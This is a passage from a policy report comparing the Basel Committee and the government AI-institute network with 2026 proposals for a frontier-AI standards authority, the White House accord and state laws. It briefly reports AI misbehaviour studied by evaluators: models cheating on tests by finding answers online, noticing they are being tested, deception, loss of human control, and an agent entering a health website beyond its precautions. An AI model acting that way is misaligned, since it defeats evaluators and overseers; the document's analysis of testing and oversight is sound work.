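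A larger American share of the budget would probably have secured the audit, but it would also have given every other country a reason to doubt WADA's independence, a problem that any US-led AI body would face from the start. Joint pressure from several governments would avoid much of this. If the governments that hold half the seats on WADA's board asked together for an audit of how it handles cases, WADA could not describe the request as one country's demand. The Europeans already agree on a common position before each meeting, and in June 2026 WADA set the terms for a review of its 2022 governance reforms, which would be a good place to raise the request. Washington would have to persuade the other governments first, and it has given up the seat it could have used to do so.

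## Bodies made up of officials: the Basel Committee and the network of government AI institutes

Governments share control of the World Anti-Doping Agency with sports organizations, but they run the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision alone. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, and it sets international minimum standards for the capital banks must hold. The network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES, also admits only public bodies. In both banking and AI, events in Washington in 2026 tested whether such a body needs any further link to governments when every member already answers to one.

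### How the Basel Committee works

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the Basel standards, a bank's capital must equal at least 8% of its assets, with each asset multiplied by a risk weight. A $1 million company loan weighted at 100% requires $80,000 of capital, while a $1 million mortgage weighted at 30% requires $24,000. A lower weight makes lending cheaper for the bank but leaves less capital to absorb losses if borrowers default. Choosing a weight is therefore partly a decision about who should bear a risk, much like choosing the number of attempts in an AI evaluation.

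The Basel Committee dates from 1974, when the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. Its members now come from 28 jurisdictions, including China, India and Brazil. Under its *Charter*, they decide by consensus and must publish every draft standard for public comment, normally for 90 days. They also undertake to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests".

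The committee reports to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, and seeks its endorsement for major decisions. The group also approves the charter, gives the committee general direction and appoints the chair from among its own members. According to the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance*, the group's members lead the same authorities that sit on the committee. A deputy governor who agrees to a weak standard in Basel therefore has to defend it to the governor at home. This supervision is close and well informed, but everyone involved works for a central bank or a supervisor, whereas the members of the IFRS Monitoring Board belong to different organisations from the accountants they oversee.

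The committee's decisions have no legal force. It is not an international organisation and has no legal personality, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains, so it relies on its members' promises to put each standard into their own rules by an agreed date. Members may set stricter rules, and where they cannot copy a standard exactly, they should come as close as possible.

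Peer review is the main check on those promises. Staff from other members compare a country's rules with the standard and publish a grade on a four-step scale, from compliant to non-compliant. In 2014 reviewers gave the EU the second-lowest grade, partly because it exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks on derivatives with industrial companies and governments, but the EU kept the exemption. A poor grade shows investors and foreign supervisors where a country's rules fall short, but it carries no penalty.

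### Basel III in the United States

The committee finished Basel III, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, in December 2017. Members were supposed to apply the final part from 2022, but the governors postponed this to 2023 because of the pandemic. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the central bank), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had to turn Basel III into rules.

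They published their first proposal in July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements by 16% across the affected banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). For the very largest banks, the increase would have been 19%, which Roland's *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (2026) compares with the later plan. Banks threatened to sue and paid for television advertisements warning that loans would become more expensive.

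The banks' best argument was that the proposal went further than Basel. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* notes that it would have applied the new method to every American bank with at least $100 billion in assets. The committee expects its standards to cover internationally active banks. The proposal also set some stricter weights than the committee had agreed, so the banks were resisting their own regulators' additions as well as the international standard. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, outlined a milder version with a 9% increase for the largest banks, but the agencies never formally proposed it. After Donald Trump returned to office, Michelle Bowman took over Barr's role and started again.

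Congress did not have to approve Basel III, because existing law already let the agencies set capital requirements. Legislators pressured the agencies instead. At a House subcommittee hearing in December 2025, the chair, Andy Barr, complained that regulators had long made American banks hold more capital than other countries required (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). That month, in the letter *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025), nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged the agencies to avoid restricting credit unnecessarily.

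The agencies published new proposals on 19 March 2026. Together with planned changes to the annual stress tests, they would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by 4.8%, and smaller banks' by more. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one in favour and the FDIC's board voted unanimously in favour, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

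Michael Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, dissented. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that weakened the rules. One concerns banks that use their own computer models to calculate how much capital their trading requires. Basel III limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. The proposal removes that limit and instead caps the requirement at the amount given by the regulators' standard formula.

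Suppose a bank's only risks come from trading, and the standard formula gives a requirement of $10 billion. If the bank's model gives $5 billion, Basel III will require $7.25 billion once its floor of 72.5% of the standard figure is fully in force. The American proposal would require only $5 billion. If the model gives $12 billion, Basel III requires the full amount, but the American proposal would require only $10 billion. Under the American proposal, the bank would hold the lower of the two figures.

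Not all of the planned reduction breaks with Basel. Barr put the effect of a smaller surcharge on the biggest banks at 3.8%, or $33 billion. The United States had set that surcharge above the international minimum, and members are free to lower theirs to the minimum. This also helps explain how both Barrs could have a point, since American banks can face high requirements overall while the rules on trading fall below the agreed standard. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) defended the package on the ground that capital would remain much higher than before the financial crisis. That is reassuring about the banks' safety, but it does not show that the package meets Basel III, which was the promise made in 2017.

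Some officials also had technical doubts. One at the FDIC, quoted by Banking Dive, questioned whether a complex standard formula can accurately measure operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud and computer failures. American officials had agreed to such a formula in Basel. Their successors were entitled to change their minds, but other countries had made concessions expecting the agreement to last.

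The charter commits members to agreed timetables, but the US proposal also lacked a start date, according to Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. The delay has affected other countries. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own version to 2027, partly to see what the US would do, and the EU later postponed its trading rules to the same year. Barr feared that a weak American version would start a "race to the bottom", but so far the clearest effect has been that other members wait for the slowest large one.

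In September 2026 Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sued the Federal Reserve, alleging that Bowman had privately discussed the open consultation with Wall Street banks, in breach of the law on how agencies make rules. The suit relied partly on press reports, including one that she had told bank leaders to support the plans and stop asking for exceptions (Price and Schroeder, 2026, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). In November the Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

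Once the rules are final, a peer review would presumably give the United States a lower grade for the missing floor. The EU's experience suggests that the grade alone would not lead the United States to restore it.

### Parliaments and the countries outside

Critics of such bodies object that officials settle important policies abroad and bring them home nearly finished. No parliament voted on the 72.5% floor before the committee agreed to it. By the time national politicians consider a standard, changing it means breaking an international commitment, and they may lack the expertise to know which parts matter.

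The committee's defenders can reply that each country still has to make the rule at home. In the EU, the European Parliament and the member states passed the final Basel III package as legislation. In the United States, the agencies held two public consultations and changed direction after an election. Basel III was therefore subject to national politics, at least in countries with large banks and strong institutions. But a national process makes a standard answerable to those who take part in it, and banks had more influence over the American outcome than depositors or taxpayers did. Depositors and taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a bank failure, but they rarely read proposals that exceed 1,500 pages in total.

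The Basel Committee is less accountable to regulators in countries outside it. Well over a hundred jurisdictions have adopted Basel standards in some form, and most had no seat on the committee when it wrote them. Non-members can attend the committee's consultative group, join its working groups as observers and meet members at a conference every two years. They can raise objections there, but only members can withhold consensus.

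Countries outside the Basel Committee are not entirely free to ignore its standards either. One of Barr's reasons for adopting Basel III was that foreign regulators would then regard American banks as subject to strong enough standards. A supervisor in London can ask hard questions of any foreign bank that wants to open there, and a small country's banks have more to lose from those questions than American banks do. Although the standards are legally voluntary for every country, those that had the least say in writing them probably find them hardest to refuse.

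### The network of AI institutes

The AI network is much newer and looser. Its members are institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

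A dozen governments might have had a claim to join the network, but a US announcement largely settled the membership. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that two US cabinet members confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, which left out Italy and Germany even though both had signed the statement that led to the network. The Basel Committee recommends new members to the governors, who consider how much a country's banks matter to world finance. A similar test for AI would make it hard to leave out China, which has some of the strongest developers but no seat in the network.

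In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing. The UK took over as coordinator.

Joint testing had begun before the launch. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the findings of the first exercise at the San Francisco meeting. Institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore had tested one of Meta's openly available language models on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later rounds covered more languages and then AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. These exercises show whether different institutes get the same result from the same test, but they do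 not determine whether a developer may release a model.

### What the guidance settles

The network's first formal guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice*, appeared in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for independent testers running existing tests that a computer can mark. It gives advice on defining the ability being tested and recording the test settings, and it contains several rules that would make results harder to distort.

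The network's most specific recommendation concerns improving prompts. A tester who adjusts the prompts until a model does well on a set of questions, then reports the score on those same questions, will overstate what the model can do. The network therefore tells testers to explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the set for tuning, and keep 20–30% unseen for the reported result.

The split makes the final score less precise. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the tester keeps 24 for the final score. If the model gets half of them right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 20 percentage points either way, compared with 10 points if all 100 were used. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. A small test may not have enough questions for both good tuning and a precise score, and a regulator reading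 the result would need to know which one the tester gave up.

Testers should also compare automatic marking with human judgements on a sample of answers, keep full records of what the model did, and look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online. They should report any case where a model mentions that it might be in a test. But a model can suspect this without mentioning it, and the network accepts that researchers are still working out how to measure unspoken suspicion.

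The guidance leaves out much of what a regulator would most want to know. It does not deal with tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, or of how much it helps a person do something dangerous, and it leaves most questions about agents to other publications. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave an example of why agents need different tests. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way.

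The guidance also does not explain how to interpret results. It sets no pass mark and does not specify whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. Leaving these questions open is defensible in a document for testers with small budgets, but it means that whoever runs the test decides them, along with the number of attempts.

Earlier in 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed five questions on which members and industry had not agreed. By July, individual institutes had written about three of them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a whole product rather than only the model inside it, Canada's about what testers should disclose, and France's about what to do first when money is short. The other two questions were whether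 every evaluation should rest on a theory of how harm would occur, and how flexible report templates should be. Members planned to turn to AI agents next.

The narrow scope helped the network work quickly. It finished the guidance about seven months after members identified common ground at the San Diego workshop, whereas the EU needed about 41 months to get one AI standard from request to citation. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members pursue the more ambitious goal of agreeing on safety frameworks, the policies developers write for handling dangerous models. That would have brought the network closer to judging companies, and agreement would surely have been harder to reach.

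### What the network lacks

In its founding joint mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations. The network has published no charter, voting rule or complaints procedure. Each member answers to its own government, but the network as a whole is accountable to no one. A developer that thought the network's guidance unfair could write to its national institute, which would have no duty to raise the matter with the other nine.

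| | Basel Committee | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Members' power at home | Most supervise banks or write rules for them | Only the EU's office appears able to enforce rules on developers |
| Founding text | Charter | Mission statement |
| How members decide | Consensus, as the charter requires | Consensus, without a published rule |
| Who oversees the group | Governors and heads of supervision | Nobody |
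| Duty to adopt the results | Yes, by an agreed date | None |
| Check on adoption | Published peer reviews | None |
| Public consultation | Compulsory for standards | Workshops with industry and researchers |

The biggest difference may be that most members of the AI institutes' network lack the legal power that Basel members have. When Basel members agree on a standard, most of them can start making it binding in their own countries. Among the AI institutes, only the EU's AI Office seems to have comparable authority, because it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody is legally obliged to heed its American counterpart. Most of the officials who write the network's guidance therefore cannot impose it, and most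 of the national regulators who might rely on it have no seat in the network. By contrast, even ISO and IEC give each national body a vote on the AI testing standards they write.

The network's advice to testers may warrant a charter even though it is voluntary, because it can acquire legal weight without anyone deciding that it should. The EU's code of practice requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network cites that requirement in its guidance. A developer could reasonably tell the AI Office that it met the requirement by following the network's methods. If the AI Office accepted this, it would be judging compliance with EU law partly by advice that had not gone through public consultation.

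The members also have not agreed on whose interests they serve. After the San Diego meeting, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stated that the US institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The institute also wanted testing practices to reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Central bankers pursue national interests in Basel too, despite the promise in their charter, but other members can appeal to that promise. The AI institutes have made no equivalent promise.

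### The American institute and the White House

The US member sits within the Commerce Department and tests advanced models, often before release. It has had three names in three years: the AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from 2025, and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House took increasing control of it during 2026.

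In April the White House removed the US institute's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days in the job. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May White House officials had the institute take down an announcement that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The institute continued to test models for the government.

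The next director resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the administration had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. PBS News also carried the story, as *AP sources* (2026). By then the institute had no permanent director, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, was filling in. The institute still published no research, although Congress had started asking why in August.

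The US institute's budget is $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts the UK institute's funding at about eight times that amount and Transformer puts it at nearly six times, although most of the leading developers are American. The difference shows in the developers' own safety reports, where Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several weaknesses in their recent models and the US institute with none. These credits are an imperfect measure, since developers choose what to publish and the US institute may have reported its findings privately.

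Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry, but the AP's report contains no example. OpenAI, one of the companies that would supposedly benefit, had urged the administration to preserve the institute's role and later called for more funding for it. The critics' concern is still reasonable, because informal instructions leave little trace and outsiders can't check the official account against an unpublished assessment.

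The administration's supporters have a practical case for these changes, since people in power often ignored the institute before. It tested Anthropic's Mythos model shortly before the Commerce Department restricted exports of the model, but according to Transformer its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Officials who work next to the president's advisers may have more influence, and perhaps a larger budget. Supporters can also argue from security, because a public report on how well a model breaks into computers could help attackers choose their tools.

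Despite that risk, testers can still publish some information. The Canadian institute's paper for the network recommends selective disclosure, in which testers publish their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details. The US institute could have published its results on reliability or bias, for example, without helping a hacker. By stopping all public assessments, it removed the evidence that Congress and other countries would need to judge its work.

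The institute answered to the elected president more directly than before, and the White House imposed consequences, including dismissal. If officials are accountable by virtue of being officials, these events were a success. Yet much of this was control in Bovens's sense, because officials told the institute in advance what it could publish. Any explanations the institute gave went to the White House in private. Neither the public nor the other members of the network, who are supposed to be developing common methods with the institute, could tell whether its technical judgement had changed.

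The Federal Reserve also changed course under the same president, but it published its new capital rules as proposals and recorded how each governor voted. Barr could set out his objections in detail and keep his job, because the law protects governors during their fixed terms. Banks, academics and campaigners had three months to comment, and Better Markets could go to court. None of this kept the United States to what it had agreed in Basel, but outsiders could see who had decided what and why. Both bodies are official members of international groups, and the difference between them came from American law, which makes the Federal Reserve's governors independent and requires a public procedure for its rules, but does neither for the AI institute.

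A regulator in Japan or Kenya that relies on the network's guidance is therefore relying partly on the domestic law of nine other members. Peer review could reduce the problem. If members had agreed to publish their test results and let one another check that they did, the other institutes could have reported that the American one had stopped publishing. They could not have forced it to resume, just as the Basel Committee could not force the EU to drop its exemption, but there would have been an official record of the lapse instead of only press reports citing unnamed sources.

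In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the institute in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, and the bill would provide $20 million a year (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the institute would eventually need about $100 million, and Kratsios agreed that it needed more. Extra money would help it compete with AI companies for staff. But the White House removed a director and stopped the public reports without cutting the budget, so a fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would do more to prevent a repeat.

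## The proposed standards authority for frontier AI

In June 2026 a US export order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with officials who had no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release its next model only to government-vetted partners. That summer the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for a more predictable system that included a role for governments. By September their companies were preparing to start a standards body without government participation.

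### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create a standards body for the most capable models. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, took FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, as his template. The federal government would oversee the body. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading experts and pay for large amounts of computing power. A model would go through these steps:

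1. The body sets the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and updates them as models improve.
2. A developer whose model reaches those scores shares it with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
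4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would make that judgement, or by when. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise route to compulsory rules.

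Hassabis wrote that the review period would be "up to 30 days", which is a maximum, although Kahn gave it as at least 30 days. Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could hand over a model two days before launch and still comply. Two days might be enough to run an automatic test, but not to find out whether a model helps a novice through weeks of laboratory work. A compulsory version would need a minimum period.

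The plan for the board is also less specific than some reports suggested. In the essay, Hassabis wrote only that the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish models for anyone to use. The proposals for an independent majority and for industry and government seats come from his interview with Axios. Neither account defines "independent". Requiring a four-year gap, as the international audit boards do for their non-practitioner seats, would rule out many of the best-qualified people because so much of the expertise is concentrated in a few companies.

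If federal oversight meant approving nearly every rule, as the SEC does for FINRA, it would fit badly with Hassabis's suggestion that the body update its tests about every quarter. The SEC can take about eight months to decide on a disputed rule, and the body would be due to replace the test twice in that time. An overseer could avoid this delay by approving the method for producing tests and leaving the individual tests to the body. The overseer would then have to notice for itself if a new test was weaker than the last.

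### Who would have the last word

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed requiring qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for an agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

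Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised with world leaders the idea of an international forum at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and set it out in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a US-led body of government representatives, technical experts and others. The body would agree on standards, analyse risks, and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow the rules.

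| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | FINRA | The FAA | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who writes the tests | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | Left open | The forum sets standards; who writes the tests is left open |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing the model | The government | Left open |
| Government's part | Oversees the body | Decides about each model | Sits in the forum |

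Suppose a tester finds that a new model completes a dangerous laboratory task in 2% of attempts. During Hassabis's voluntary phase, the developer would decide whether to release the model anyway. Under Amodei's plan, an official would decide and would have to defend the decision to elected politicians and probably in court. Altman's forum would presumably have a rule about such results, but a country that thought the rule too lax or too strict would be in a weak position to object, because it could lose access to the models if it refused to follow the rule. Governments would then be partly accountable to the standard-setter, which could punish them.

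That is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same article, which Reece (2026) reproduces, where Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Americans could hold a US-led forum to account through their own government, but most of the people who would live under its standards are not Americans.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found more agreement than difference among the three plans. All three called for outside testing before release, only for the most powerful models, and on terms set by the United States. They were less specific about the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework that OpenAI published in June for leaving the measurement methods, the thresholds and the choice of assessing institutions largely to others. Those choices make up an evaluation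 standard, so a government could have accepted any of the three plans without knowing how strict it would be.

### The White House draft

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. The proposal left open how the regulator would assess models, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do.

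The SEC has no special knowledge of AI, but Kahn explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Congress gave it that authority for the securities business, however. The administration could have asked developers to join a new body voluntarily, but forcing them to obey it would almost certainly have required a new law. Given the court rulings on horseracing, that law would also have needed to let an agency review and change the body's rules.

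The draft never became an executive order. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on a Chinese financial news site, 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, because officials who already disliked the idea could cite the objections of two powerful companies. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

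### A body without the government

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

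李 gives the fullest summary of what the authority would do:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- set qualifications for independent auditors;
- define which models count as frontier models.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing institute lacked the resources to keep up and wanted the authority to add to its work. The group had not settled how the authority and the institute would divide the testing, who could join the authority, or what would happen to a developer that ignored a standard. It had discussed possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's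 science adviser, but had not approached everyone on the list.

A well-known chair who had served in government might make the authority more credible, but a former official is not accountable to any government. Under the plan, public authorities could not appoint or dismiss anyone, approve the budget or send a standard back. The authority would have weaker ties to governments than the IASB had in 2008, when EU law at least provided a procedure for endorsing the IASB's standards.

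The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The three companies already had a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft to work on safety and standards. Someone who had been involved in the forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and politicians sometimes create new institutions to respond to public worry.

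### The joint commitment

The White House soon found a less demanding arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House called it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the regulator, both signed.

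Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

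In all four layers, accountability stops within the company. The auditor reports to the directors, whose main duty is to the company and its shareholders, and no public authority has a right to see the report. In Bovens's terms, the managers are accountable to their own board, which has some value, but the company is not accountable to a regulator. Trump described the commitment as "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

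The agreement leaves the government's future role almost entirely open. According to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies will meet to establish standards and best practices, and it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The quoted passages contain no voting rule, no duty to publish the standards and no test for when a law becomes necessary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

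The Federal Trade Commission's existing power to act against companies that deceive customers might give the promises some force. A developer that advertised independent audits but never underwent one would be taking a legal risk. The risk would be much lower if it underwent a weak audit, because nobody has defined what makes an audit good.

On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its directors' committee will aim to have met. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards the auditors will check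 against, and before the Standards Authority, if it launches in early 2027, can say who is qualified to be an auditor. These auditors could still do careful work, but readers would find it hard to compare one company's audit with another's.

The deadlines show that officials can press companies to act without a statute. They come closer to accountability than the September text did, because each company had to discuss its progress with someone outside the company. But the administration has not said what it will do if a company misses a deadline.

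### Laws that could give the standards force

A private standard can acquire legal effect even if no government has formally recognised the body that wrote it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use national and international standards and industry best practice. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If Google wrote the authority's test methods into its framework, California could penalise Google for departing from them, even though no Californian official would have reviewed them. Google could also rewrite its framework to remove the methods, and they would then no longer bind it.

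Amodei groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, as transparency laws. Such laws make a developer's practices public but leave most of the choice of methods to the developer. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the three states' laws as the beginnings of a national standard. Lehane runs global affairs at OpenAI, which would also find a single federal rule simpler to follow. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI's June framework was much more specific about overriding state laws with federal law than about measuring risk. Congress could end up removing the states' rules before the national tests exist.

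Other proposals would have governments license evaluators. In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Amodei's option of authorised private testers is similar. In both, the government approves the evaluators rather than a common standard, and the evaluators may use their own methods.

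Suppose one licensed evaluator gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task and another gives it a hundred. The first test costs less and is much more likely to miss a rare ability. If both certificates carry the same legal benefit, a developer has two reasons to choose the weaker test, and the more careful evaluator will lose customers. The licensing authority can prevent this by inspecting evaluators' methods or setting a minimum number of attempts, but it then has to write its own standard or adopt another body's.

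The Standards Authority could fill that gap if a state required licensed evaluators to use its standards. It could instead apply for a licence itself, but a body that developers fund and run would struggle to pass any serious test of independence from them.

Australia may go further. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate compulsory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and respond to updated standards, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On the same day the government published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into an official health website, which OpenAI's own precautions had not prevented.

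The Australian plan had no draft law, start date or threshold, and did not specify who could carry out an evaluation. The country's AI institute would advise the regulator as global standards developed, and the institute might draw on the work of the Standards Authority, the network of government institutes it belongs to, or ISO. Australia would choose whose tests to accept and could change that choice later, but it would have little influence over their content unless it joined with other countries.

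### Why other governments might not accept it

Stan notes that on 22 September, two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed both national and international standards. Three American companies were planning their own body, which is quite different from international oversight, and neither the statement nor the speech created an institution that could supervise it.

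Other efforts were still at the stage of principles. Britain wanted to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build a coalition of willing regulators, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December executives from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia attended the launch of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. The most prominent supporter was Hassabis, who had given up running Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy. The principles concern human dignity and shared responsibility for foreseeable harm, and their backers did not design them as the basis for regulation.

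In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in response to the July proposals, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy predicted that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards. They recommended reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. This would be easy to do and would give those governments information they now lack. Seats alone would not give them much control, though, as the United States found at the World Anti-Doping Agency, where one government has at most one vote in 16.

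Even without a US government role in its design, a British or Japanese regulator relying on the authority would still depend on companies that the US government can command. The US government can cut off foreign access to an American model whoever tests it, and the export order of June 2026 had nothing to do with a standards body. By contrast, removing the American role would have helped reassure other governments about ICANN, because they objected to the American contract for years.

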